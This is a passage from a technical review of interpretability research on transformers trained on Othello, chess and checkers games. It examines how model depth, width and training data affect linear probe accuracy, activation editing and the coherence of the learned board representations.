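The 2-, 4- and 8-layer models have similar probe accuracies at the same layer. At layer 2, they score 79.2%, 78.4% and 80.2%, respectively. The 8-layer model is 1.2 points ahead of the 4-layer model at layer 4 but 1.2 points behind it at layer 1. With one reported run per size, differences of about a point could easily be due to chance.

At their best layers, the 8-layer model's probe accuracy is 6.6 points higher than the 4-layer model's. The 8-layer model already leads by 1.2 points at layer 4 and gains the other 5.4 between layers 4 and 7, so more than four fifths of its lead comes from layers that the smaller model doesn't have. The same calculation for the 2-layer and 8-layer models gives 86%. This agrees with the Othello sweep, in which Hazineh and colleagues found about equal accuracy at equal layers.

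Only the 1-layer model breaks the pattern, scoring 5 to 7 points below the first layers of the other models. The first layer of a deeper model can prepare input for later layers, for example by assembling characters into moves, but this would be of little use in a 1-layer model.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that more parameters help the model learn a better representation of the board. Their results are consistent with this but can't separate the effect of parameter count from that of depth, because both double from the 4-layer model to the 8-layer one.

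### Valid games without an accurate board

Joshi and colleagues tested the models' play by generating 100 games from each at several points in training and counting the games in which every move was legal.

| Training steps | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 54% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 91% |
| 300,000 | 0% | 6% | 90% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 0% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

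By the end of training, the 4-layer and 8-layer models both produced only valid games, with 4,802 and 4,808 legal moves respectively. Yet the 4-layer model's probes get about 50% more squares wrong than the 8-layer model's. The paper's text lists the models' validity as 90% and 99%, which matches the results at 300,000 steps instead of the final ones. It also calls these figures shares of legal moves, although the table counts whole games. The paper doesn't specify which stage of training the probes read. If it was 300,000 steps, the 8-layer model had both more valid games and more accurate probes, so the two models would no longer show that probe accuracy can differ when play is equal.

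Memorization could explain how the 4-layer model plays valid games without accurately representing the board. Training ran for 600,000 steps of 100 sequences each. If each sequence was one game, every game appeared about 2,700 times during training, compared with about nine times for the chess models. The whole training set holds at most 9 million characters, fewer than the 4-layer model has parameters. A model that reproduces games from its training data makes only legal moves, even if its board representation is inaccurate. Karvonen checked his chess games for copying, but the checkers paper reports no such check.

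Comparisons between models can depend heavily on when training stops. The 2-layer model made 7 legal moves in 100 games after 100,000 training steps, and 4,693 after 600,000. At 300,000 steps, two layers would have looked nearly useless for checkers.

### Different data at the same size

The second 8-layer checkers model trained on 16 million random games, about 700 times as many as the first. Its best accuracy is 87.2%, only 0.6 points higher. Accuracy at each layer differs more between the two models. On random games, the first three layers do slightly worse than the untrained network, and then accuracy jumps from 74.9% to 87.0% within two layers. On human games, accuracy is already above the untrained network's at layer 1 and rises slowly until layer 5. Human players repeat familiar openings, so a model can probably predict part of the board before it has computed the effects of the moves.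 The comparison with the untrained network is approximate because the paper doesn't state which games were used for that baseline.

This model played badly. Joshi and colleagues report that it made only around 100 valid moves, even at the end of training. If they again generated 100 games, that is about one legal move per game before its first mistake. The board has barely changed by then, so poor board tracking is unlikely to be the cause. A problem with the training or with how the games were generated seems more likely. A shortage of games can't fully explain the low accuracies in checkers, since this model had as many games as the chess models and its probes still got 12.8% of squares wrong.

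In Othello, the choice of data made a much larger difference. Li and colleagues trained their human-game model on about 112,000 championship games. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the random-game model, and its lowest nonlinear probe error was 9.4%, as reported earlier. The lowest probe error in an 8-layer model can therefore be about as high as the 9.2% that Hazineh and colleagues found after the first layer of their model, although the two studies used different probes and labels.

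The training data also changed which layer gives the most accurate board probe. Probe error is lowest at layer 4 in the championship model and at layer 7 in the random-game model, though both models have the same depth. Probes became accurate at about the same fraction of depth in the two chess models, but those models trained on the same games, which weakens any general rule based on them.

The two Othello data sets differ in how the moves were chosen as well as in the number of games. Championship players choose strong moves, so predicting their games depends less on knowing which weak moves are legal. Karvonen suspected that the small number of games was the problem, and used about 120 times as many for chess. Probes recovered the board accurately from his 8-layer model, which shows that human games can be enough. But chess is a different game, so this doesn't directly test his explanation.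 Training an Othello model on 112,000 random games would test it directly, because only the number of games would change.

### Size and data in chess

Two chess studies varied model size and the number of games together, though neither used board probes. *Watching a Language Model Learning Chess* (Stöckl, 2021) compared the small, medium and large versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. By the usual formula, their layers hold about 85, 302 and 708 million parameters, so even the smallest is larger than any model in the three probe sweeps. The training sets had 99,604, 577,202 and 2,163,417 games. Stöckl had the models continue games from given positions and counted the legal moves they made before the first illegal one.

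Training on more games clearly improved the results for the same training time, while model size had no clear effect. This was true for positions ten moves into real games and for positions reached by ten random moves, though all the models made only a few legal moves from the random positions. From standard openings, the medium model trained on the medium amount of data did best.

This does not prove that size is unimportant. Stöckl's comparison puts larger models at a disadvantage because they get through fewer games in the same training time. The large model has no result for the largest number of games because training took too long. Stöckl also appears to have started from versions of GPT-2 already trained on English text. Finally, how often a model makes legal moves is a poor substitute for probe accuracy, as the checkers models show.

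His results also show that predictive accuracy and perplexity, a standard measure of prediction loss, can be misleading measures of progress. The models trained on the fewest games learned fastest by these measures but made the fewest legal moves, as we would expect if they were memorizing games.

Toshniwal and colleagues trained three sizes of model on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games. They gave each model the moves of a game followed by the square of a piece that could move, and checked whether the model gave a square that the piece could legally reach. The table shows the percentage of legal answers for pieces other than the one the player actually moved. These answers depend less on guessing the player's plan.

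| Training games | 12 layers, width 768 | 16 layers, width 768 | 24 layers, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |
| 50,000 | 85.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| 200,000 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 94.6 |

For the 12-layer model, the larger data set of 200,000 games cut illegal answers from 34.5% to 8.1%. Adding four layers at the same width cut them further, to 5.3%. With 15,000 games, the largest model did worst. Its disadvantage was clearer for the piece that the player actually moved, where 67.8% of its answers were legal, compared with 74.0% for the smallest model.

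The apparent effect of size can therefore reverse depending on the amount of data. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training games that don't carry over to others. The gain from 12 to 16 layers is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from 1,000 prompts and one reported run, and it disappears for the piece the player actually moved (97.7% and 97.5%).

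The checkers sweep used 22,607 games, which is in the range where the larger chess models had no clear advantage. The deeper checkers models still did better, but they were much smaller than the chess models, and one sweep in this range isn't enough to establish how much depth would help with ample data.

### Width

All three probe sweeps appear to have kept the width at 512, so they can't show whether board-state probes are more accurate on wider models. Recent work hasn't tested this either. The models in *MetaOthello* all have eight layers and a width of 512, as does the one that Cao and colleagues studied.

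A few narrower Othello models exist. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained one with 6 layers, a width of 128 and 1.2 million parameters, about a twentieth of the usual number. They applied sparse autoencoders to the output of each part of the network and found many features for the contents of squares in layers 2 to 5 (counting from 1) and features for legal moves in layer 6. In one example, the feed-forward network of layer 2 combined three consecutive moves along a line to compute that the middle disc had flipped.

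So a model a quarter of the usual width can still represent squares and compute at least some flips. He and colleagues report no probe accuracy, so we don't know how accurately it represents the whole board. A full Othello board can take up 128 directions, which would fill this model's entire residual stream and leave no room for past moves or scores for the next one. If the model represents all of these, some directions must overlap. He and colleagues estimate that each residual stream has about 1,000 active features, or about eight per dimension. Overlap could make the probes less accurate, but the model might avoid most of the harm by overlapping features that are rarely active together.

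A second small model, in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), is narrower than usual and has 6 layers, two fewer than the model used by Nanda and colleagues. Its probe scores are lower than theirs, but the scores are correlations between predicted and true values, so they can't be converted into per-square accuracies. Even if both papers used the same measure, we couldn't tell whether a lower score came from depth or width.

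*Chess-World-Model* covers widths from 128 to 512 but changes depth at the same time, from one layer to six. Its models train directly on the board, so they aren't evidence of what a model learns from moves alone. Their vocabulary has 20,482 tokens because each combination of departure square, arrival square and promotion gets its own. At width 128, the vectors for these tokens take up about 2.6 million parameters, more than 80% of the total in the smallest models. Total parameter count is then a poor measure of how much computation a model can do, and a fair comparison should count the parameters in the layers separately.

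### A design that would separate them

In the usual design, any two of depth, width and parameter count determine the third, but a grid of models can still show which matters most. The table gives approximate parameter counts, in millions, for nine models.

| Depth | Width 360 | Width 512 | Width 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 6.2 | 12.6 | 24.9 |
| 8 layers | 12.4 | 25.2 | 49.8 |
| 16 layers | 24.9 | 50.3 | 99.5 |

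Each column varies depth at a constant width, as the existing sweeps do, and each row varies width at a constant depth. Along the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right, the models go from deep and narrow to shallow and wide while the parameter count stays at about 25 million. If the 16-layer model on this diagonal had the highest probe accuracy, depth would matter beyond the parameters it adds. If the 4-layer model did, width would be more valuable than depth at this size. Equal accuracies would suggest that parameter count is what matters, at least within this range.

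Another check is to widen the feed-forward networks, which normally expand the vector to four times its width. Expanding it to eight times would raise the 8-layer model of width 512 from 25 to 42 million parameters without changing its depth or the width of its residual stream.

Each model in the grid would need several runs from different random starts, because the one-point differences between checkers models at the same layer could be due to chance. Five runs each would mean training 45 models. If training time grows in proportion to parameter count, and the 8-layer model takes 72 hours on one graphics card as in Karvonen's chess experiments, the whole grid would take about 4,400 card-hours, or a little over three weeks on a machine with eight cards. Othello would probably take less time because its games are much shorter.

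A program can also generate as many random Othello games as needed, so no model would have to see the same game twice. This would remove the overfitting that complicates the checkers and chess results. The learning rate needs tuning for each model, since a rate that suits a shallow network may be too high for a deep one. The checkers and chess sweeps used the same rate for all sizes, whereas *Chess-World-Model* chose the training settings separately for each size and architecture. A wider model also gives its linear probe more weights. Reducing all activations to the same number of dimensions before fitting the probe would show whether this affects the result.

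Finally, the comparison should include models with equal loss on games they haven't trained on. After the same number of training steps, a larger model usually predicts moves better, and its higher probe accuracy may simply accompany the better predictions. Researchers could save each model regularly during training and compare versions with the same loss. In random Othello games, a position with $k$ equally likely legal moves has a minimum loss of $\ln k$, so the average excess over this minimum measures how much a model still has to learn.

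Matching on loss compares a small model near the end of its training with a large one that is still improving, so it is useful to compare models after equal training as well. If probes recovered the board more accurately from deeper models after equal training but not at equal loss, depth would help mainly by making the model a better predictor. If the advantage remained at equal loss, depth would affect how the model represents the game even when its predictions are no better.

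## Whether larger models use the board they encode

An accurate probe shows that a model's activations encode the board, but the model might not use that encoding to choose its moves. Researchers test this by editing the encoded board, as Li and colleagues did with their Othello model, and checking whether the moves change to match. The few comparisons between model sizes suggest that editing works in all but the shallowest models, and that further depth adds little.

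### Editing one square

Karvonen tests this in chess by deleting a single piece from the board the model encodes. The model reads a game and picks a move, such as pawn from c2 to c3. The probe for c2 has a direction for "own pawn", and Karvonen subtracts this direction from the residual stream at several layers, leaving the game record unchanged. He then samples five moves from the edited model and checks whether they are legal on a board with no pawn on c2.

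If $w$ is the probe's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, the new activation is

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

and the score for a pawn on c2 falls by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$. The score along any other direction $v$ changes too, unless $v$ is perpendicular to $w$:

$$v \cdot x' = v \cdot x - \alpha\,\frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

This may explain why the other pawns became less distinct in the probe's output after Karvonen deleted the c2 pawn.

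The table gives the percentage of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, judged on the edited board | 41.0 | 40.5 |
| Edited model, judged on the edited board | 90.4 | 92.0 |
| Edited model, judged on the original board | 81.8 | 85.4 |

The unedited models score only about 41% because they often move the piece that the edited board lacks. The last row is evidence that the edits do more than discourage moves with that piece, which alone could raise the score. The edited 8-layer model's moves are legal on the edited board 8.6 percentage points more often than on the original, so at least 8.6% of its moves are legal only on the edited board, such as a queen moving to the vacated square. For the 16-layer model, the figure is at least 6.6%. The edited models therefore treat the square as empty at least some of the time.

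Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested whether adding a random vector to a chess model's activations changes its predictions as much as adding a vector of the same length in the probe's direction. The model has 12 layers, a width of 768 and about 85 million parameters, and was trained on 94 million online games played by humans and bots. The random vector left the model's top prediction unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe's direction. Over nearly 500,000 edits, the model's total probability for legal continuations on the edited board averaged 88.8%, compared with 41.0% without an edit.

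### Edits in shallow and deep models

Hazineh and colleagues tested their Othello models differently. They took a position with two possible next moves, played one, and changed the encoded board to match what the other move would have produced. If the model uses the encoded board, its scores for the following move should resemble those it gives after the other move. They measured this resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional, and averaged it over 50 games.

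In the one-layer models, the edits had no such effect, although linear probes get about 90% of squares right. The model with four layers and one head per layer has half the parameters of the one with eight layers and eight heads per layer, but the two behaved much alike. This comparison relies on plotted curves, which don't count legal moves. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that a very small model may be enough for the board to affect the moves.

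Edits to the encoded board may fail in one-layer models for two reasons. The model may choose moves by rules of thumb and never use a board. Or the edit may come too late, because the probe reads the stream after the model's only layer. An edit there can affect the moves only through the final matrix that converts the stream into scores, and a single matrix can't check the combinations of squares that determine whether a move traps any discs. Edits after the last layer also fail in the 8-layer model, which does use its board. A fairer test would edit the one-layer model between its attention heads and its feed-forward network, but nobody appears to have tried this. The results also don't show whether two or three layers would be enough for a model to use its board.

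In chess, 8.0% of the 16-layer model's moves are illegal after an edit to its encoded board, compared with 9.6% for the 8-layer model, a reduction of one sixth. Probe errors fall by more than half. The larger model therefore encodes the board clearly more accurately but responds to edits only slightly more reliably.

Even this small advantage may not come from size, because Karvonen tuned the edits separately for each model, without an exhaustive search, and reports the best result for each. He edited four layers of the smaller model at strength 1.5 and five layers of the larger one at strength 2.0. With 5,000 positions, the choice of positions probably doesn't explain the gap of 1.6 percentage points.

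Edits are sensitive to this tuning. In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) varied the strength $\eta$, measured relative to the length of the normalised activation, over the first 25 moves of 500 games. A suitable strength, such as 0.3, gave about 92% legal probability, but the range of strengths that worked was narrow and changed over the game. They found that its centre at move $x$ is close to

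$$H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7\,e^{-x}$$

When Karvonen searched for an edit strength that worked for each move separately, the model played legal moves about 98% of the time. This is an upper limit because the search uses the answer, but it suggests that most of the remaining failures come from the editing method. Choosing the strength better could raise the legal-move rate by more than the gap between the two model sizes.

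### Why editing and probing peak at different layers

In Hazineh and colleagues' 8-layer model, edits work best in the middle layers and fail in the last two, where probes are most accurate. Edits also work better early in the game. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on simpler statistical cues late in the game, when few moves remain.

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, measured both effects at every layer of another 8-layer Othello model. Instead of pushing along a probe's direction, one of their methods trains a small network to predict the residual stream from the board. They then overwrite the stream with this network's output for a board on which one disc has changed colour. Their Edit Index compares the model's predictions with the legal moves before and after the change, on the squares where legality differs:

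$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{original}} - d_{\text{edited}}}{d_{\text{original}} + d_{\text{edited}}}$$

Each $d$ is the distance between the model's predictions and the correct ones for that board. The index is +1 if the predictions fit the edited board exactly and −1 if they fit the original. A second measure, Edit Fidelity, is the share of the total prediction error that the edit removes, so a negative value means the edit increased the error. The table compares these results with Karvonen's edits to single layers of his 8-layer chess model. Probe skill is the share of a simple guess's errors that a nonlinear probe avoids.

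| Layer | Chess: legal moves after edit | Othello: probe skill | Othello: Edit Index | Othello: Edit Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.810 | −0.20 | −0.99 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.879 | −0.03 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 47.6% | 0.927 | +0.26 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 73.4% | 0.952 | +0.57 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 85.5% | 0.966 | +0.81 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 77.2% | 0.974 | +0.39 | −0.21 |
| 7 | 56.8% | 0.975 | +0.22 | −1.03 |
| 8 | 42.5% | 0.976 | +0.16 | −2.08 |

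Editing works best at layer 5 in both games. In Othello, probe skill keeps rising slightly up to the last layer, where editing does the most damage. In chess, an edit at layer 8 barely improves on the unedited model's 41%, although a linear probe there still gets about 96% of squares right. The best layer for editing comes one layer before the board is fully readable. Linear probes at that layer still got about 14% of squares wrong in a short fitting run.

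The two curves separate because a probe only needs the information to be present, while an edit also needs later layers to use it. An edit in an early layer comes too soon because the attention heads of later layers are still collecting the actual moves from earlier tokens and adding evidence for the original board. An edit in a late layer comes after the model has worked out which moves are legal. The board can stay readable long after the model has finished using it because layers add to the residual stream without replacing its contents.

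Brodjian and colleagues tested this account by blocking attention to earlier tokens in the later layers. Prediction loss rose by only 0.013 nats (units based on natural logarithms) when the block started at layer 7, and by 0.076 when it started at layer 6. Starting at layer 5 or earlier raised the loss by more than 0.258. The model has therefore gathered nearly all the information required from past moves by the end of layer 5, and the remaining layers can compute the next move from the current token's stream alone.

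The 12-layer chess model has a similar pattern. Edits have very little effect at layer 1, work best from layer 3 to layer 7, and work less well after that. Probe accuracy peaks at about 95% at layers 7 and 8. The two ranges overlap at layer 7, so they are less sharply separated than in Othello.

These results don't show how the best layer for editing changes with size. The 12-layer model differs from Karvonen's in width, notation and training data, and Karvonen reports single-layer edits only for his smaller model. In his 16-layer model, he edited every second layer from 6 to 14 at once. Single-layer edits there would show whether the model starts using the board only around layer 12. If edits worked best at layer 6 or 7, the model would be using board information well before a linear probe can read it accurately.

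### Whether an editable board is a coherent one

A model can respond to edits and still apply the rules of the game inconsistently. A model with a coherent internal board would predict the same legal moves for a position regardless of the move order that produced it, and would never reply to a legal sequence with an illegal move. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models give the same predictions for the same state and different ones for different states, and found that generative models can fail this test even when they predict the next step accurately. Their main result does not address how performance on the test changes with model size.

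*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (February 2026) looks for illegal replies directly. A chess model plays Black against a program that makes only legal moves. The most effective program picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. Every test starts from one of 1,000 openings taken from the model's training games.

None of the 24 models tested always replied legally. The program forced an illegal move in about 97% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games, and in about 39% against one trained on 16 million human games. On ordinary test games, models trained on this much data made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time. When the tests began with 60 random moves instead of a familiar opening, the model trained on human games failed 86% of the time, so its ability to play legally evidently depends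 on staying close to positions that people reach.

The study also questions whether the models use the board that probes find. A program that picked moves to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible was much less effective at provoking illegal moves. Against the model trained on human games, only 19% of the illegal moves it provoked would have been legal on the probe's board, so errors in that board can't explain the other 81%. Small changes to the last layer's activations that would improve the move prediction were nearly perpendicular to those that would improve the probe's board. The study concludes that the decoded board has no causal role in most of the models.

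This conclusion goes too far, because the probes read only the last layer. Edits at the last layer have little useful effect even in models whose moves clearly change after an edit at layer 5, so the board encoded there may be left over from earlier computation. Karvonen's chess models learned from the same collection of 16 million human games, and edits to their earlier layers do change their moves. However, the choice of layer doesn't explain the illegal replies. A model may use its board for most predictions and still apply the rules through separate heuristics that fail in unusual positions.

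Davis and colleagues offer some evidence for coherence in their 12-layer model. They compared activations from move sequences that reach the same position by different routes. The average cosine similarity between these activations exceeded that of activations in general by 0.04 at the start of the network, 0.54 at layer 7 and 0.70 at layer 12. Davis and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents the position independently of the route. But two routes to the same position usually share most of their moves and are about equally long, which would also make the activations similar. A stricter test would be to compare these sequences with games of the same length that share as many moves but reach different positions.

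Brodjian and colleagues changed the rules of Othello. In two variants, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, and in two, discs never flip. They used the same architecture and amount of training throughout. The table shows how well a linear probe reads each board and how well two kinds of edit work. One of these, the probe edit, makes the smallest change to the activation that moves a linear probe's output towards the edited board.

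| Rules | Linear probe skill | Edit Index, probe edit | Edit Index, overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

In the last variant, a probe can read the board perfectly, but neither method can edit it. Without flips, every game fills the board in the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its colour. A probe can therefore read the colour from the list of occupied squares, even on an untrained network, and the model doesn't need to represent colour separately.

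Brodjian and colleagues explain such results by saying that training does not reward a model for keeping more than the smallest summary of past moves that allows the best possible predictions. In standard Othello, this summary is probably close to the full board, but simpler rules may allow a coarser one. Their models already predict almost as well as possible, so they argue that training would not reward larger models for representing more of the board. If this is right, the game determines whether a well-trained model has an editable board, and size matters mainly for models too small to predict well. The one-layer, one-head Othello model is clearly too small, since about 5% of its moves are illegal. Chess models trained on human games are harder to classify because nobody knows the lowest loss they could reach.

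A failed edit can also be misleading, because the result can depend on how the overwriting network was trained. In the variant with adjacent placement and no flips, overwriting worked well (an index of +0.86) when Brodjian and colleagues trained the network on a single point in the game instead of all points at once. A successful edit does not prove that the model represents the state a researcher has in mind, either. In a simulated world of moving discs, overwriting changed the predicted images correctly, but apparently by writing a partial picture of the next image instead of the discs' positions.

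Neither of the 2026 studies that challenge the link between decoding and use varied model size. All 24 chess models in the adversarial tests have 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Brodjian and colleagues used only models with 8 layers and about 25 million parameters, and they acknowledge that some of their findings may be specific to that depth. An easy first comparison would be to run the adversarial program against Karvonen's 8-layer and 16-layer models, which are public and were trained on the same games.

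## Whether small-model results predict what larger models contain

The published size sweeps stop at 16 layers and 50 million parameters, so any claim about how a larger model represents the board is an extrapolation. The Othello and chess results suggest different rules for extrapolating, and in a model with 32 layers, the depth of the general language model LLaMA-2-7B, the layers they predict are 18 apart.

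### Two rules that conflict

In Othello, probes are about equally accurate at the same layer of shallow and deep models. If this holds at any depth, the probe accuracy $A_l(L)$ at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers depends only on the layer number:

$$A_l(L) = f(l)$$

This is the equal-layer rule. In chess, the board is nearly complete three quarters of the way through both the 8-layer and the 16-layer model. The equal-fraction rule extends this to any depth, so that the board is complete at layer

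$$l^* \approx 0.75\,L$$

| Depth of model | Board complete, equal-layer rule | Board complete, equal-fraction rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | never | layer 3 |
| 8 layers | layer 6 | layer 6 |
| 16 layers | layer 6 | layer 12 |
| 32 layers | layer 6 | layer 24 |

The rules agree at 8 layers, the only depth that the Othello and chess sweeps share. At 32 layers, the choice of rule affects which layers a researcher should probe. Layer 6 is 19% of the way through a 32-layer model, which corresponds to a point between layers 1 and 2 of the 8-layer chess model, where probes do no better than on an untrained network. If the equal-fraction rule is right, a researcher who probed only layer 6 could wrongly conclude that the 32-layer model did not represent the board.

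Neither rule holds across both games. The equal-layer rule predicts that the 16-layer chess model would have a complete board at layer 6, but it took until layer 12. The equal-fraction rule predicts that a 4-layer Othello model would reach about 99.5% at layer 3, but the curves in Hazineh and colleagues' paper show it close to 97.1%, the 8-layer model's accuracy at layer 3. The equal-layer rule could still hold within Othello, and the equal-fraction rule within chess.

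The equal-layer rule has not yet failed in Othello, and a 16-layer Othello model would test it. The rule predicts an error rate of about 0.5% at layer 6. If the whole accuracy curve instead stretches in proportion to depth, layer 6 should match layer 3 of the 8-layer model, with an error rate of about 2.9%. In chess, the equal-fraction rule would fail if a 32-layer model had a complete board representation by layer 12.

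### Whether tokens, data or depth can reconcile them

The chess models first have to assemble single characters into moves, but this should take about the same number of layers in any model, so it would not explain why the board appears six layers later in the deeper chess model. The checkers models also read single characters, yet those with two, four and eight layers have similar probe accuracy at the same layer.

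The type of game record doesn't explain the difference well either. The chess sweep and the main checkers sweep both used human games, but only the chess results fit the equal-fraction rule. The checkers data set was tiny, however, so the amount of data may have had an effect.

A better explanation may be that the sweeps cover different depths relative to what each game requires. Othello probe accuracy rises until layer 6, so models with one or four layers would need all of them to compute the board. This would produce equal accuracy at equal layers. Both chess models may have more layers than they need, so the deeper one could spread the computation over more layers. The checkers results also fit this explanation, because probe accuracy in the 8-layer model rises until layer 7. If the explanation is right, a 16-layer Othello model might finish computing the board after layer 6, and a 4-layer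 chess model should resemble the first four layers of the 8-layer one. A 32-layer model could finish anywhere from layer 6 to about layer 24, because the explanation does not require the computation to spread in proportion to depth.

*Chess-World-Model* provides some evidence that Karvonen's 16-layer chess model has more layers than it needs to track the board. A four-layer transformer gets all 64 squares and 11 other facts right in 99.86% of positions from human games, while the best layer of Karvonen's model yields a perfect board in perhaps 77 to 87% of positions. The comparison is uneven because the four-layer model receives each move as one token that names both squares, and is trained directly on the board. Still, if a 32-layer model completed its board only at layer 24, the cause would probably be the notation or the training objective, not the difficulty of tracking the game.

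### Chess as a state-tracking problem

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) treats chess as a state-tracking problem, in which a model must find the final board from a starting board and a list of moves. Using complexity theory, the paper argues that, if a widely held conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem for games of every length.

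The argument starts from an earlier result that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows polynomially with input length. The circuits may include threshold gates, which switch on when at least a set number of their inputs are on. Such circuits can do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

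Given five balls in a row and a long list of swaps, such as "swap 1 and 3, then 3 and 5", finding where each ball ends up is one of the hardest problems in a class called NC¹. Merrill and colleagues encode this problem in chess by placing a rook and four queens on a8 to e8 and translating each rearrangement of the balls into a fixed series of moves that rearranges the pieces in the same way. Any system that could track every chess game could therefore solve every ball problem.

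The limit on transformers depends on the unproven conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes. If they are, the ball problem and chess both lie outside TC⁰.

Even if the conjecture is true, it hardly constrains the models in the size sweeps, because it concerns games of unlimited length. An Othello game on the usual board has at most 60 moves. Chess games end eventually because of the draw rules, which the proof leaves out. The proof also uses a specially constructed starting position and a notation that names both squares of each move. Merrill and colleagues note that standard notation, which Karvonen used, may make tracking easier.

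For games of limited length, a modest number of layers can be enough. A move from square $s$ to square $t$ changes the board $b$ into a new board $b'$ in which

$$b'(t) = b(s), \qquad b'(s) = \text{empty}$$

and the other squares stay the same. (Castling, en passant and promotion need extra rules.) Two successive moves combine into a single map that gives, for each square, the earlier square its contents came from, or "empty". This map has 64 entries no matter how many moves it covers. A network could therefore combine moves in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds for $n$ moves. The human test games in *Chess-World-Model* average 69 half-moves (moves by one player), so seven rounds would cover an average game. Doubling its length would add only one more.

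The 4-layer transformer's results suggest that even fewer rounds may be enough. To identify the piece on a chess square, a model only has to trace that piece's own moves, and 69 half-moves spread over 32 pieces average about two each. Othello has no equally simple shortcut, because each flip depends on the colours of other discs.

This reasoning suggests that computing the board state for a given kind of game takes a minimum number of layers, regardless of how many the model has. But the 16-layer chess model shows that a trained model may compute the board later than that minimum.

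### How transformers compare with recurrent models

*Chess-World-Model* tests how much the theoretical limit matters in practice by comparing transformers with three recurrent architectures: SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. A recurrent network updates its state after every move, so it can perform more sequential steps in longer games. The table shows the percentage of positions in which all 75 facts are correct. All the models trained on human games, and the random test games have the same lengths as the human ones. The recurrent columns give the lowest and highest of the three scores.

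| Layers and width | Transformer, human games | Recurrent, human games | Transformer, random games | Recurrent, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 128 | 26.69 | 41.23–51.97 | 12.38 | 19.44–26.47 |
| 2 layers, 256 | 74.44 | 96.57–99.12 | 39.10 | 74.65–88.43 |
| 4 layers, 384 | 99.86 | 99.85–99.94 | 92.51 | 94.40–98.06 |
| 6 layers, 512 | 99.96 | 99.95–99.99 | 97.38 | 96.60–99.03 |

The two-layer transformer gets about a quarter of positions from human games wrong, compared with less than 4% for any recurrent model. With four layers, it matches the recurrent models on human games, and with six it outperforms SLiCE on random games. Depth and width increase together, so either could explain the improvement, but the transformer's disadvantage is small at sizes well below those of current language models.

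The complexity classes also don't explain much of the gap at two layers. Merrill and colleagues prove that Mamba, an earlier recurrent design, has essentially the same limit as a transformer. *Chess-World-Model* puts its successor, Mamba-2, in the same less expressive group, but with two layers Mamba-2 gets 94.40% of human positions right, 20 percentage points more than the transformer.

In random games that aren't cut to human lengths, which average 328 half-moves, the 6-layer transformer's accuracy falls sharply as the game goes on. It gets 99.99% of positions completely right in the first 20 half-moves, 37.61% around half-move 330 and 0.04% around half-move 410. Although this drop resembles the failure that theory predicts, a likelier cause is that the training games were much shorter, since all three recurrent models also score zero by half-move 500. The errors are also small. Around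 half-move 410, the transformer still gets 96.04% of the individual facts right, or all but about three of the 75, and some of its errors concern move counters instead of pieces.

The kind of test game matters more than the theoretical limit when extrapolating from small models to larger ones. Going from four layers to six lowers the transformer's error rate by 0.10 percentage points on human games but by 4.87 points on random games of the same length, so probing on human games alone could miss an improvement with size.

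### Comparing whole representations

Probes can find equally accurate boards in two models without revealing whether the models represent games in the same way overall. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard compare the activations directly. They run two models on the same games and collect the final-layer activations $F_1$ and $F_2$. They then find the linear map that best aligns them:

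$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert W F_1 - F_2 \rVert$$

The alignment score is the average cosine similarity after mapping. The supervised version fits the map to matching positions from 1,000 games, while the unsupervised version fits it without information about which positions match.

The seven models range from the smallest GPT-2 to versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. When trained on all the random games, each makes an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, but the alignment scores come from models trained on only 20,000 games. The table shows some of the scores for random games, in per cent.

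| Models aligned | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Bart | 93.1 | 91.3 |
| GPT-2 and T5 | 85.0 | 80.1 |
| Bart and Mistral | 79.1 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 | 80.1 | 84.9 |
| LLaMA-2 and Mistral | 74.2 | 72.6 |

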